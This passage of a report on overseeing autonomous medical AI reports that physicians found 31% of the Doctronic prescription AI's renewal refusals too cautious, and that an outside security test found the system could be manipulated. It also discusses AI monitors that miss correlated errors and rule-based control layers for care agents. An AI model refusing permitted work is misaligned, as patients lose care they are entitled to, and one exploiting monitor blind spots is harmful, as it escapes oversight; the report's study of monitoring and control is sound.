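The hospital should also draw its whole sample from the X-rays that ChestLink cleared and no radiologist read. ChestLink might clear one X-ray in seven at a general hospital, so a random sample of 300 from all the X-rays would include only about 43 cleared ones. If ChestLink was right about all 43, the hospital could rule out only error rates above about 7% among cleared X-rays.

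This calculation holds only if reviewers notice every error. If they notice only half, 300 apparently clean cases rule out only error rates above 2%, not above 1%. Clinicians can also mistake a correct output for an error. In the Vietnamese trial of MedLog, a model used signals from a wearable sensor to warn that tetanus was getting worse. For one patient, clinicians dismissed or were unsure about five alerts in the six hours before the disease became severe. A hospital that counted every dismissed alert as a false alarm would have underrated the model.

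Sampling is weakest for forecasts, because a reviewer can't see which scores are wrong.

### Monitoring for drift

To check a forecast for drift, a hospital has to compare predictions with outcomes over time. In the earlier example of a gait sensor, 18% of unflagged people fell within a year. Suppose a clinic wants to notice if that rises to 22%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise (known as 80% power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of unflagged people it must follow is:

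n = [1.96 × √(0.18 × 0.82) + 0.84 × √(0.22 × 0.78)]² / (0.22 − 0.18)² ≈ 760

The sensor in that example left 758 of 1,000 people unflagged, so the clinic would have to follow nearly all of them for a year. That is enough only if the clinic already knows the 18% baseline. If it has to measure the baseline in a separate group, it needs about 1,570 people in each group.

Even if the share of unflagged patients who fall has really increased, the model may be as accurate as before. If the share of all patients who fall rises from 30% to 36%, perhaps because the clinic is seeing frailer people, the share among unflagged patients will reach 22% with the same sensitivity and specificity. The clinic may still need to change the threshold, but retraining the model on better data wouldn't necessarily help.

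*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four models at a large health care organization for 18 to 24 months. All four performed worse over that time, although nobody changed them. The table compares results from before release with results from after the first six months of use. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal. A lower slope means that the predictions are too extreme, so high predicted risks tend to be too high and low ones too low.

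| What the model predicts | AUC | Calibration slope | Wait for outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 0.82 → 0.78 | 1.01 → 0.71 | 1–3 days |
| Sepsis | 0.80 → 0.75 | 0.99 → 0.69 | 3–14 days |
| A diagnosis in outpatients | 0.84 → 0.82 | 1.02 → 0.85 | 2–8 weeks |
| Bad outcomes after a scan | 0.86 → 0.79 | 1.03 → 0.89 | 7–30 days |

Calibration usually worsened before the AUC did. During the first six months, the intensive care model's AUC fell only from 0.82 to 0.81, but its calibration slope fell to 0.88. A hospital that watched only the AUC would have noticed the problem later. The loss of calibration was more closely linked to missing and late data than to changes in patients' demographics, and a hospital can see missing data long before it knows the outcomes. The evidence comes from four models in one organization, and the links may not be causal, but it supports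 monitoring inputs and calibration together.

Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. If a hospital runs a separate test each month with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it has a 46% chance of at least one in a year. A common solution is a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up deviations over time and signals when the total passes a limit. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) argues that monitoring should routinely use sound statistical methods of this general kind.

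### Errors hidden by averages

A model can work well on average but fail badly for a small group. Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, used MedLog to monitor Epic's model for missed appointments. For evening appointments, the model predicted that 32% of patients would miss their visit, but 58.5% did. Evening appointments made up 0.07% of nearly three million predictions, so the error had almost no effect on the overall results. Women's health accounted for 42% of evening appointments but 6% of those at other times, and the model had apparently not learned how these patients behaved.

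Overall AUCs would not have shown how much the BEACON model's performance in Bern varied between patient groups. For circulatory failure, its AUC was 0.81 for women and 0.87 for men. For respiratory failure, it was 0.97 for patients under 50 but 0.82 for those aged 65 or over.

Small groups also produce misleading alarms. In one 18-day period, the gap between the sexes in Bern grew so large that the CUSUM crossed its warning limit, but it soon fell again. Noori and colleagues attribute the spike to small numbers. The unit had 64 female patients in 114 days, or about ten in each 18-day period. A clinic would need about 15,200 unflagged patients in total to detect the rise in missed falls from 18% to 22% in a group that made up 5% of them. Subgroup checks also can't find a problem in a group that the hospital doesn't record, such as people with darker skin if nobody notes skin tone.

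### How outcomes can mislead

Outcomes often arrive too late to protect the patients whose data reveal the problem. Suppose a phone update makes a gait tool less accurate, and a clinic scores 100 people a month, of whom 76 are unflagged. The clinic needs ten months to score 760 unflagged people and another year to learn whether the last of them fell. By then, it will have scored 2,200 people with the faulty version. It could count falls within three months instead, but there would be fewer, so a change would be harder to detect.

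If a clinic follows up only flagged patients, a model can even seem to improve while it misses more people. Suppose a new sensor gives slightly lower scores, so fewer people cross the threshold:

| Of 1,000 people, 300 of whom fall | Old sensor | New sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 242 | 140 |
| Flagged, and fall | 165 (68%) | 105 (75%) |
| Not flagged, but fall | 135 | 195 |

A clinic that phones only the flagged patients sees its success rate rise from 68% to 75% but misses the 60 additional people who fell without a warning. To detect such errors, it also has to phone at least a random sample of unflagged patients.

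Something similar may happen within a hospital. In Bern, 74% of patients had a lactate test in the four hours after a BEACON alarm, compared with 60% in similar periods without one. The alarm may not have caused the extra tests, because doctors could have noticed the same signs of deterioration. But if it did, patients with low scores get fewer tests than those with alarms, so their data become outdated, which lowers their scores further.

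Successful prevention can also make a good model look wrong. Suppose that 68 of 100 flagged people would fall without help, and an exercise program prevents a quarter of those falls. Only 51 people fall, so the model seems to have raised 49 false alarms instead of 32. If the developer retrains the model on these records, it may underestimate such patients' risk without the program and stop flagging them for it.

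Finding errors requires measuring a model's effect on patients as well as its accuracy. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* warns that before-and-after comparisons can't separate a model's effect from other changes over time. A randomized trial can isolate that effect. The article cites preliminary results from a trial of CONCERN, an early warning system for hospital patients, that showed a 35.6% reduction in deaths. A hospital that judged such a system only by how many flagged patients died could mistake prevented deaths for prediction errors.

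### When to switch the model off

Monitoring protects patients only if someone acts on bad results. A hospital should decide in advance which results require action, because after an alarm it is easy to find reasons to wait for more data. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of earlier reviews, found that practical standards for when to act, how often to check and how to correct a model remain incomplete. There is also little direct evidence of how hospitals retire models, according to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*.

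The difficulty is partly statistical. Suppose dermatologists recheck 600 benign results each quarter from a skin cancer program that normally misses cancer in 0.5% of them. They would expect to find about three missed cancers. The hospital could pause the program when they find six, or wait until they find eight:

| Chance of a pause in one quarter | Pause at six | Pause at eight |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate still 0.5% | 8% | 1% |
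| Miss rate has doubled to 1% | 55% | 26% |
| Miss rate has tripled to 1.5% | 88% | 68% |

With the higher limit, the hospital would rarely pause a good program, but in any one quarter it would probably fail to notice that the miss rate had doubled. The lower limit would catch more of these increases but would pause a good program about once every three years. The choice depends on how much harm a pause does. If a hospital turns off a sepsis alert, ordinary care continues, but if it turns off a program that discharges patients with harmless moles, those patients need dermatologists, who may no longer have time for them. A shutdown rule therefore needs a named person to carry it out and a plan for who will do the program's work.

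Some failures, such as a lost data feed or the wrong software version, should stop a model without any statistical analysis. In other cases, the hospital can switch off part of the model. Clinicians in Bern complained about frequent BEACON alarms just after admission. The records showed that 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour, when doctors were already paying close attention, and that the alarms were about as common in patients who later deteriorated as in those who stayed stable. The unit stopped sending doctors alerts from that hour and kept the rest.

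### How often hospitals monitor their models

Among American hospitals that use predictive models, 79% said they evaluated or monitored at least some models after introducing them, and 58% said they did so for all or most (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*). Another 18% didn't know. About half of the hospitals invited to the 2024 survey responded. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found that small and rural hospitals were less likely to respond, though both teams weighted their results to adjust for such differences.

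These figures don't measure how good the monitoring is. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025) reports interviews with 21 experts, who described much weaker monitoring than the figures suggest. One chief medical informatics officer said that their institution had no monitoring about five years earlier and then started with a yearly check. The study found no well-resourced, structured maintenance plan, even at large academic centers, and nearly all the failures the experts described had been found by chance or through improvised checks. The interviews don't represent all hospitals, but they are compatible with the survey, since a hospital that checks its models once a year can truthfully report that it monitors them. The FDA's idea of lighter testing before release in return for monitoring afterwards would need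 much more than a yearly check.

One of the experts described a laboratory computer system that produced wrong results for six months before a researcher noticed that the data made no sense. This is a single anonymous account, and the system wasn't a prediction model. However, any model that used those results would have had wrong inputs for just as long. Epic's first sepsis model is a better documented case of late discovery. The Michigan study that revealed the cases it missed appeared three years after the model's release.

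### Using a second AI as the monitor

A second AI system could check every output at little cost, unlike a human reviewer. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, tested this on an FDA-cleared program that looks for bleeding in brain scans. They trained five other models to do the same task and counted how many agreed with the program on each of 2,919 scans. Low agreement signaled that a radiologist should look more carefully.

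The program was wrong on 592 scans. At least one of the five models disagreed with it on 454 of these, and all five made the same mistake on the other 138. Fang and colleagues report that such shared mistakes occurred on about 4% of all scans, but they made up 23% of the program's errors. When the program and all five models agreed, they were wrong about one time in 12.

This happens because the models' errors are related. A very faint bleed, or a calcium deposit that resembles one, can cause all of the models to misclassify the same scan. If each of the five were wrong one time in five, independently of the others, all five would be wrong together on only about one scan in 3,000, and probably on none of the program's 592 errors. Buying a monitor from a different company may not help much if both companies trained their models on similar images.

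The monitor was also least useful for cases the program did not flag. When the program reported bleeding in a group where 5% of patients had it, the monitor's warnings could improve accuracy by 38% in relative terms, with false warnings in 0.14% of cases. When the program reported no bleeding, they could improve it by 0.41%, with false warnings in 1.4% of cases. The program was already right about 98% of the time in those cases, so there were few errors to find.

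Asking the same model again is a weak check, because it can give the same wrong answer every time. At a hospital system in San Diego, Noori and colleagues compared repeated answers from a language model that reads patients' records for reports on sepsis care. The answers agreed 95.4% of the time on average, and less often when the model had to interpret doctors' notes. Reviewers can use disagreements to find answers that need a human check.

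Another approach uses fixed rules instead of a second learned model. In *ClinGuard*, Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026) propose a separate layer of software to supervise AI agents that arrange referrals and other care. Before an agent can act, the layer checks the action against written policies and can approve it, return it for revision, block it or send it to a person. If results get worse, a "circuit breaker" reduces what the agent may do alone. Fixed rules are less likely to share a language model's mistakes, but they catch only problems that somebody anticipated. Wu and colleagues demonstrated the system on stored records and do not claim that it improves care.

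A monitor's false alarms also matter. Wu and colleagues describe an earlier system that stopped all 162 staged attacks on AI agents, but its developers didn't test it on harmless messages, so a system that blocked everything would have had the same score.

An automated monitor would make fewer of the same errors as the model if it used different information. For example, a program could search later hospital records for skin cancers among patients whom the software had discharged, or for fractures among people with low fall-risk scores. It would find errors late and miss patients who went elsewhere for care, but it would not depend on the photograph or the recording of a person's walk that the model had used.

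## Who should supervise a model that works alone?

The best supervisor for a model that works alone is someone who can find out what happens to the patients it doesn't flag and can switch it off. In health care, that is usually the hospital or clinic that uses the model. But a hospital that dropped case-by-case review to save money has a reason not to look closely for mistakes, so someone outside has to supervise the hospital.

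Supervision is hard to arrange because the people who understand a model often don't control how it is used. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in other regulated industries, such as finance. A developer knows its model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it, and customers may never hear of those weaknesses. Similarly, in medicine, Epic knows how it built its sepsis model, but each hospital holds the records of which patients later developed sepsis.

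The arrangements in use or under discussion divide the job in different ways:

| Supervisor | What they see | What they can stop | Who supervises them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital review board | Plans and tests, mostly before release | Often nothing directly, because many boards only advise | The hospital's leaders |
| Accreditor | Policies and records, at occasional visits | A hospital's accreditation | The federal Medicare agency |
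| Staff assigned under the EU's AI Act | Outputs and logs | The model's use at their hospital | National authorities |
| Physician with a written protocol (proposed) | The cases the protocol selects | The model's functions at one practice | A state medical board or Medicare |
| Utah's AI office | Monthly reports from the company | The whole pilot | The state government |

### A hospital's own board

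Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital system, set up a review board in 2022 for digital tools developed by its own staff. Loufek, Vidal and colleagues (2024) explain in *Embedding Internal Accountability Into Health Care Institutions* that existing committees covered research, privacy and purchased products, but not tools built in-house. Most of the voting members are practicing physicians, and the board also includes people from law, engineering, research and business.

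Most of the tools fall outside device law and take a fast track. The team spends a few hours gathering evidence, and regulatory experts review it in about 30 minutes. A tool that may be a medical device gets a full review, which often takes two weeks and includes at least one board meeting. The board then classifies the tool's regulatory risk, recommends whether Mayo should go to the FDA, and advises on safeguards. (The published article leaves question marks in its own caseload figures, so it is unclear how many reviews the board has done.)

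This process is a sensible way to keep doctors from accidentally building unregulated devices. But because it follows device law, a fall-risk calculator may qualify for the fast track even if a ward later acts on its scores without anyone reading them. The board could fix this by asking every team whether a clinician will check each output and requiring a new review if the answer changes.

None of the Mayo board's three main tasks involves monitoring a tool in use. The board makes recommendations to other committees and executives, who decide what to do. Loufek and colleagues call the board independent, but while it may be independent of the teams it reviews, it is not independent of Mayo. Smaller hospitals would also struggle to copy it, since Mayo hired specialists from the medical device industry to make it work.

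### Accreditation and voluntary guidance

An accreditor could provide some of the missing outside pressure. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. The guidance recommends that hospitals set up formal AI governance, tell patients about AI where appropriate, protect data, monitor quality, report safety problems confidentially, assess risk and bias, and train staff.

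The guidance is voluntary, so a hospital doesn't lose accreditation for ignoring it. The Joint Commission's real power comes from Medicare, which accepts its accreditation as evidence that a hospital meets federal conditions. Losing accreditation may put a large part of a hospital's income at risk.

Even a binding version might not reveal much. Surveyors usually visit only about every three years, and it is easier for them to confirm that a monitoring policy exists than that it works. They would learn more by asking for a list of every model whose output nobody reads and, for each one, the latest check of its unflagged cases and the name of the person who can turn it off.

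### Can a hospital meet Europe's duties without checking every case?

The EU's AI Act will make some of this compulsory for high-risk systems when the delayed rules take effect. Article 14 requires makers to design systems that people can oversee effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it, as Dennstädt and colleagues explain. Deployers must also follow the maker's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs.

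Neither article requires a person to read each output. Article 14 requires oversight to suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context, which would make little sense if the law banned autonomous use. For software that identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, it also normally requires at least two people to verify each match before anyone acts on it. The lawmakers evidently knew how to require a check of every case, but they did not require one for medicine.

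It is harder to say what counts as being able to override an output. If ChestLink clears an X-ray and the patient leaves, a radiologist who never learns of the result has no real chance to change it. A hospital could provide that chance by listing the cleared X-rays, letting the referring doctor request a human reading, and checking a sample soon enough to call patients back. These measures would probably let it meet both articles without per-case review. Otherwise, its overseers would have authority they couldn't use in practice, and a strict regulator could reasonably find the oversight ineffective.

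A deployer must keep the required logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. That minimum is too short for a tool that predicts falls over 12 months, because a clinic that deleted its predictions after six months could never compare them with the full year of falls.

A deployer that has reason to think a system poses a risk must suspend its use and tell the maker and the authorities. Breaking the rules for high-risk systems can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The law gives hospitals a reason to create the job of overseer, but it doesn't provide people to do it. Only 26% of hospital representatives in an EU study felt ready for their new duties, according to Dennstädt and colleagues.

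### Treating software like a nurse practitioner

American states already supervise people who diagnose and prescribe without being doctors. Nurse practitioners, who are nurses with advanced training, can work independently in some states. In others they need a written agreement with a physician, or must work under a physician's direction. Morrell, Shachar and Weiss (2022), in *The oversight of autonomous artificial intelligence*, propose three similar levels for software:

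- **Independent:** The software works without a physician's oversight, but only on the tasks and patients for which the FDA has authorized it.
- **Collaborative:** A physician writes a protocol that says which functions are switched on and how to check them. If the software treats ear infections, for example, the physician might review every tenth prescription, or every prescription for a child.
- **Supervisory:** A physician reviews every decision before it takes effect.

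The FDA would choose the level according to the product's risk, the quality of the evidence, and how well its data represent the intended patients. The physician would have to work at the practice that uses the software, specialize in the relevant field, and be trained to oversee it. If problems arose, a regulator could revoke the protocol, or even the physician's authority to have one. Morrell and colleagues think that state medical boards may be best suited to do this. Medicare could also enforce the rules by making a protocol a condition of payment.

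The collaborative level is the most useful part of the proposal. It gives a model a named supervisor who works where the patients are, can adjust the amount of checking and can switch off functions. It would also make it harder for a hospital to drop human review without telling anyone, because the protocol has to record who checks what.

The comparison with nurses is weaker on independence. Morrell and colleagues cite a systematic review in which independent nurse practitioners improved access to care without lowering its quality, and they expect software to bring similar benefits. But a nurse practitioner can notice that a patient looks much sicker than the chart suggests and call a doctor. A model can do so only if its developer gave it the right data and a rule for referring such cases. A nurse who makes a serious mistake may also lose their license and livelihood. Software can't be punished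 this way, so any penalty has to fall on the company or on the people who chose to use it.

Scale is another difference. Morrell and colleagues count it as an advantage that software can treat many patients in many places at once, but its mistakes can also affect many patients at once. A faulty update can affect every clinic that installs it on the same day, far more than the one practice affected by a nurse's bad habit. A physician who reviews every tenth case at one clinic may see too few errors to recognize the pattern, so someone also has to combine the results from all the clinics.

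The proposed levels also depend heavily on how serious the disease is. Software that diagnoses or treats a critical condition could always need a physician to review each decision. If regulators put melanoma or lung cancer in that group, DERM and ChestLink could no longer work without that review, however accurate they were. The experiments on human review give little reason to assume that the added review would make patients safer. It would be better to set the level by how often the software is wrong in cases nobody reviews, and by what happens to the patients affected.

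Morrell and colleagues assume that most or all of these products will be used where a physician is available. But a runner using a gait app has no physician available, and Tanzania's tuberculosis programs have few radiologists.

### Licensing the software itself

Legislators in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have gone further and introduced bills to license AI medical services directly, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press report. The report quotes Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, who thinks Utah has in effect already given a medical license to something that isn't human. He and other experts don't oppose AI prescribing, but they want it to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors.

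Unlike device authorization, a state license could set conditions on how a clinic uses an AI system as well as on what its maker sells, because states regulate the practice of medicine. States could also suspend the license if the system's performance declined. Licensing, like the FDA's idea of a licensing exam, suits a chatbot better than a narrow prediction model.

Suspending a program's license would disrupt care more widely than suspending a doctor's. When a medical board suspends one doctor, colleagues can usually take over the patients. If a state suspended a program that half its clinics used, all those clinics would lose it at once. A license would therefore need a backup plan, as any shutdown rule would. It would also need a company that has to answer for the program.

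States and the FDA would also have to agree on who is in charge. Executives at Doctronic, the company behind Utah's prescription service, consider their AI part of medical practice, which states regulate. Some experts believe it now falls under the FDA's authority. The executives wouldn't tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the agency's permission.

### Utah's staged release

Doctronic's service is the clearest American example of a planned move away from human review. Its chatbot interviews the patient and applies clinical guidelines to decide whether to renew an existing prescription. It isn't a pure prediction model, because it outputs a decision rather than a probability, but Utah's staged approach to releasing it could still work for prediction models.

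Utah can temporarily waive certain rules for companies that test AI under an agreement with the state. The terms are set out in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft". The service started in January 2026 and covers about 190 drugs. It can't start new treatments, change doses or renew controlled substances. Human review decreases in three phases:

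| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

The system must pass a case to a physician if the case falls outside the guidelines, looks complex or contains conflicting information, or if a national pharmacy database shows a newer prescription with a different dose. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a human review at any point, and pharmacists see that an AI system produced the renewal.

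The agreement is much less clear about what allows the company to move to the next phase. It lists measures, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark for them. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce says the system must first show "consistent safety". By contrast, the IDx-DR trial had to show that the system's sensitivity was above a threshold the researchers had set in advance.

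The number of cases is also small. If physicians found no errors in 250 renewals, they could rule out an error rate above about 1.2%. But 250 patients across 190 drugs average little more than one per drug, so the review could easily miss a problem with one medicine. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes a stricter design, in which physicians review the first 250 requests for each group of medicines. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases in the second phase, whereas the agreement requires a review of all of them.

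### What Utah has learned so far

The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months. According to Fierce Healthcare, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second physician reviewed the rest. At least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of these cases, so the second physician sided with the AI in about two-thirds of the disputed ones. Reviewing only the disagreements can raise the agreement rate but never lower it, so 91% is the fairer figure.

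The AI declined to renew the other 28%, and physicians considered 31% of those decisions too cautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company can tune the system to approve more. If it does, the earlier reviews will be of a different system, so the count of reviewed cases should start again.

Later figures, which journalists obtained and Nonalgorithmic summarizes, show 2,317 requests from January through September. The AI completed fewer than 600 of them, or under 26%. This is far below 72%, perhaps because many requests ended before the AI reached a recommendation. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both physicians disagreed with the AI and raised a safety concern. If all 13 were among the completed requests, they make up more than 2% of those requests.

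Doctronic has reported no adverse events. This is reassuring about the pilot but is weak evidence of how the AI would perform alone, because in the first phase a physician had to approve each renewal before the pharmacy received it. The 13 disputed renewals are better evidence, since cases like these would reach patients in the third phase unless the system learned to escalate them.

The AI can escalate only problems that it can detect. Some drugs on the list, such as levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid, require blood tests for safe use. Nonalgorithmic cites a *JAMA Internal Medicine* article that found no public evidence that the system can see laboratory results or doctors' notes. Utah has considered whether to require access to patients' records, and the *Policy Memorandum* (2026) from its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy compares the benefits of access with the information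 that clinicians usually have when they renew prescriptions. That comparison is fair because human renewals can be hasty too, although a hurried doctor who has the record can still check it.

### Who supervises Utah's pilot?

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can cancel the pilot at any time, which gives it more power than most supervisors of medical AI. But it depends largely on Doctronic for information, since the company sends the monthly reports and its own physicians review the AI's decisions. About three months in, the office wrote in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents and did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. An outside security test had found that people might be able to manipulate the system, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

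The groups with the most medical knowledge had little power over the pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it learned of the agreement only after the fact, and 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused, pointing out that a physician was still approving every renewal and that the board's role is advisory. The American College of Physicians (2026) then urged the board to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight. The state and the board have since formed a joint working group, and ten volunteer clinicians are reviewing Doctronic's results.

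Utah agreed not to discipline a Doctronic physician merely for being the named prescriber, as long as that physician relied on the AI and had no direct contact with the patient. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) notes that Doctronic is also protected from the state's unprofessional conduct laws if it keeps to the contract. It would be unfair to punish a doctor for a decision the doctor never made, but under this arrangement a patient can learn very little from the name on the prescription about who is accountable.

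Doctronic has malpractice insurance, according to Nonalgorithmic, which doesn't name the insurer. The agreement requires the company to have adequate financial resources and to protect the state from claims, but its terms don't mention insurance. Patients keep their right to seek legal remedies.

Utah expanded the program in October 2026. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by four companies and reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the state is also bringing in outside evaluators. Outside evaluation is an improvement on a company evaluating its own work. One new pilot lets AI issue first-time prescriptions for acne, but doctors must review every case, according to *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?*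 (KLIF, 2026).

A gait tool could go through similar phases, but a clinic would have to wait for the outcomes of each group before moving to the next phase, because nobody can check a 12-month fall prediction by looking at it.

### Who hears about mistakes?

Supervisors outside the hospital depend on incident reports, but Morrell and colleagues cite an FDA estimate that only 0.5% of incidents involving medical devices are reported. The rate is likely to be even lower for software that works alone, because its users are often patients, who can't easily tell that a result was wrong. Doctronic must report harmful outcomes only if it becomes aware of them, which is a weak duty because the company may never see the patient again.

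Regulators could make missed cases easier to count by requiring reports of those found in routine sampling, even if the patient came to no harm. Pooling these reports could reveal a fault too rare for one hospital to notice.

Public registers don't fill this gap. The FDA publishes a list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorized, but the list doesn't show which hospitals use them or whether a clinician checks the results. The AI Act creates an EU database for many of the high-risk uses in Annex III, and public bodies must also register their own use there. Most AI that is high-risk because it is a medical device doesn't have to be registered in it. Utah has been more open, since anyone can read the Doctronic agreement and the state's updates.

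### Notice and the right to a human decision

Utah also has unusually clear rules on notifying patients. Before the AI discusses a renewal, Doctronic must tell patients that they are dealing with AI, how it will use their data, and how to complain to the state. Patients must confirm receiving this information.

European patients may be told less about the use of AI in decisions about them than European workers are. Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, deployers must tell people when they use a high-risk system from Annex III to make or assist decisions about them. This covers employment decisions but generally not diagnoses by a medical device. Data protection law partly fills the gap by restricting decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. It usually requires explicit consent when these decisions rely on health data, and people can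 then ask for human intervention and contest the decision. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that producing a score can itself count as such a decision if another organization relies heavily on it. A company that scores job applicants on their gait could therefore have its own duties under this law, even if the employer makes the final choice.

The patients who most need these rights have the hardest time using them. Someone with a low sepsis score doesn't know the score exists and receives no decision to contest. The right to a human reading is of little use in a clinic without a radiologist. Notice works best when it comes with advice a patient can act on, such as DERM's instruction to seek help if a mole keeps changing.

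### Who supervises a gait tool?

Outside the physiotherapy clinic, most gait tools have neither a professional who can question the score nor a device regulator. If someone uses a phone app, only the company oversees it, and the company can change the algorithm but usually doesn't learn which users fell.

A professional team may have a doctor, but that doctor works for the organization that wants the athlete to play. In Europe, the AI Act will require clubs to assign a trained overseer to any tool meant for decisions about players' work, and to inform players and their representatives before using it. American players depend more on their unions. Since 2017, the National Basketball Association's labor agreement has provided for a joint committee of the league and the players' union to review wearable devices, and it bars teams from using the data in contract negotiations. This is a good arrangement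 because the people affected by the scores help choose the supervisor. Most warehouse workers have no such committee, and hospital accreditation doesn't cover their employer.

The armed forces have the least outside supervision, since the AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes and a recruit can hardly refuse a test. A commander may order the screening, receive the score and decide how to use it without a military doctor seeing it. But the armed forces are well placed to find mistakes, because they keep medical records on everyone they train. The study of Marine officer candidates used only the scores and the school's injury records to show how little the tools could predict. A military medical service could run the same comparison every year, provided it didn't report to the commander who bought the tool.

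## Who is liable in law when an unchecked prediction causes harm?

A patient harmed by an unchecked prediction can usually sue the clinician, the clinic and the developer, but may lose against all three. She generally has to prove that someone was careless or that a product was defective, and that this caused her injury. Causation is often the hardest part to prove when a model failed to flag her, because she must show what would have happened if it had.

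In a hypothetical case, a clinic records a 78-year-old woman's walk once a year with a sensor worn at the waist, and software rates her risk of falling as low. The clinic sends people with high scores to a physical therapist for an exercise program and offers the others nothing. No clinician looks at the low scores. Four months later, she falls in her kitchen and breaks a hip. Before the test, she had told a nurse about two recent stumbles, and the nurse had noted them in her record, which the software doesn't read.

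In the United States, her claims would look roughly like this:

| Defendant | Usual claim | What she must prove, besides her injury and its cause | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Malpractice, a form of negligence | Care fell below the professional standard | The clinician never saw the score |
| Clinic | Negligence by its staff or by the clinic itself | An employee was careless, or the clinic chose or supervised the tool carelessly | The clinic holds most of the evidence |
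| Developer | Product liability or negligence | The tool was defective, or its warnings were inadequate | A known miss rate isn't necessarily a defect |

### The clinician and the clinic

McNair and Price explain that liability claims depend mainly on state law, which sets the standard of care. For a clinician, the standard is usually what a reasonably competent colleague would have done in the same situation, and both sides call experts to describe it.

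Her best evidence is the nurse's note about her two stumbles. An expert could say that a competent clinician who knew about them would have asked about medication, eyesight and dizziness, whatever the software's rating. The US Preventive Services Task Force recommends exercise programs for people aged 65 or over who are at increased risk of falling. Without the note, her case against the clinician is much weaker, because the clinic's protocol never brought her to the clinician's attention.

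Following common practice is a strong defense, but courts can reject it. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Washington Supreme Court held two eye doctors liable for not giving a patient under 40 a simple glaucoma test, although their profession didn't routinely test people that young. Other courts have seldom followed the decision. The standard of care can also change in favor of software. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* describes an emerging argument that doctors could be negligent for not using a highly accurate AI tool, though a gait sensor that misses almost half of the people who fall is far less accurate than that.

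The clinic is a more promising defendant. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for harm its employees negligently cause in their work. If the nurse should have told a doctor about the stumbles, the clinic is liable for that mistake. Software is not an employee, but *Ethical and Legal Challenges* discusses treating it like one. The article also describes a proposed "non-delegable" duty, which would keep a provider responsible for safe care even if it gives the task to a machine.

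A health care organization can also be liable for its own negligence. Since *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital*, a 1965 Illinois decision, many states have recognized that hospitals themselves owe patients duties, such as adopting adequate safety rules and supervising care. Courts apply this doctrine mainly to hospitals, so a small clinic may face an ordinary negligence claim instead. Under either theory, the patient could argue that the clinic never tested the tool on its own patients, ignored published advice against using wearables alone to rule out falls, and had no way to notice missed cases.

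Monitoring records can help either side in a lawsuit. If the clinic found that the model's misses were rising and did nothing, its records would be damaging evidence. A clinic that never monitored the model has no such records, but a jury may consider that failure negligent.

### Is a risk score a product?

Product liability law lets a person injured by a defective product recover damages from its maker. In American law, a product can be defective in its manufacture, its design or its warnings. A claim over a manufacturing defect doesn't require proof of carelessness, but in many states the tests for design and warning defects resemble the test for negligence.

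Courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. The closest case, *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), concerned the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score that New Jersey judges use when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. A mother sued over the score, alleging that a man released with its help had killed her son. A federal appeals court held that the assessment was not a product under New Jersey law because nobody distributed it commercially and because information and recommendations are not products. The decision does not bind later courts.

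A Florida trial judge was more open to such claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a chatbot and a teenager's suicide. The judge allowed product claims to proceed insofar as they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The gait tool is easier to call a product than the New Jersey score because a company sells it, perhaps with a sensor. But if the patient complains only that "low risk" was wrong, the developer can argue that her claim is about information.

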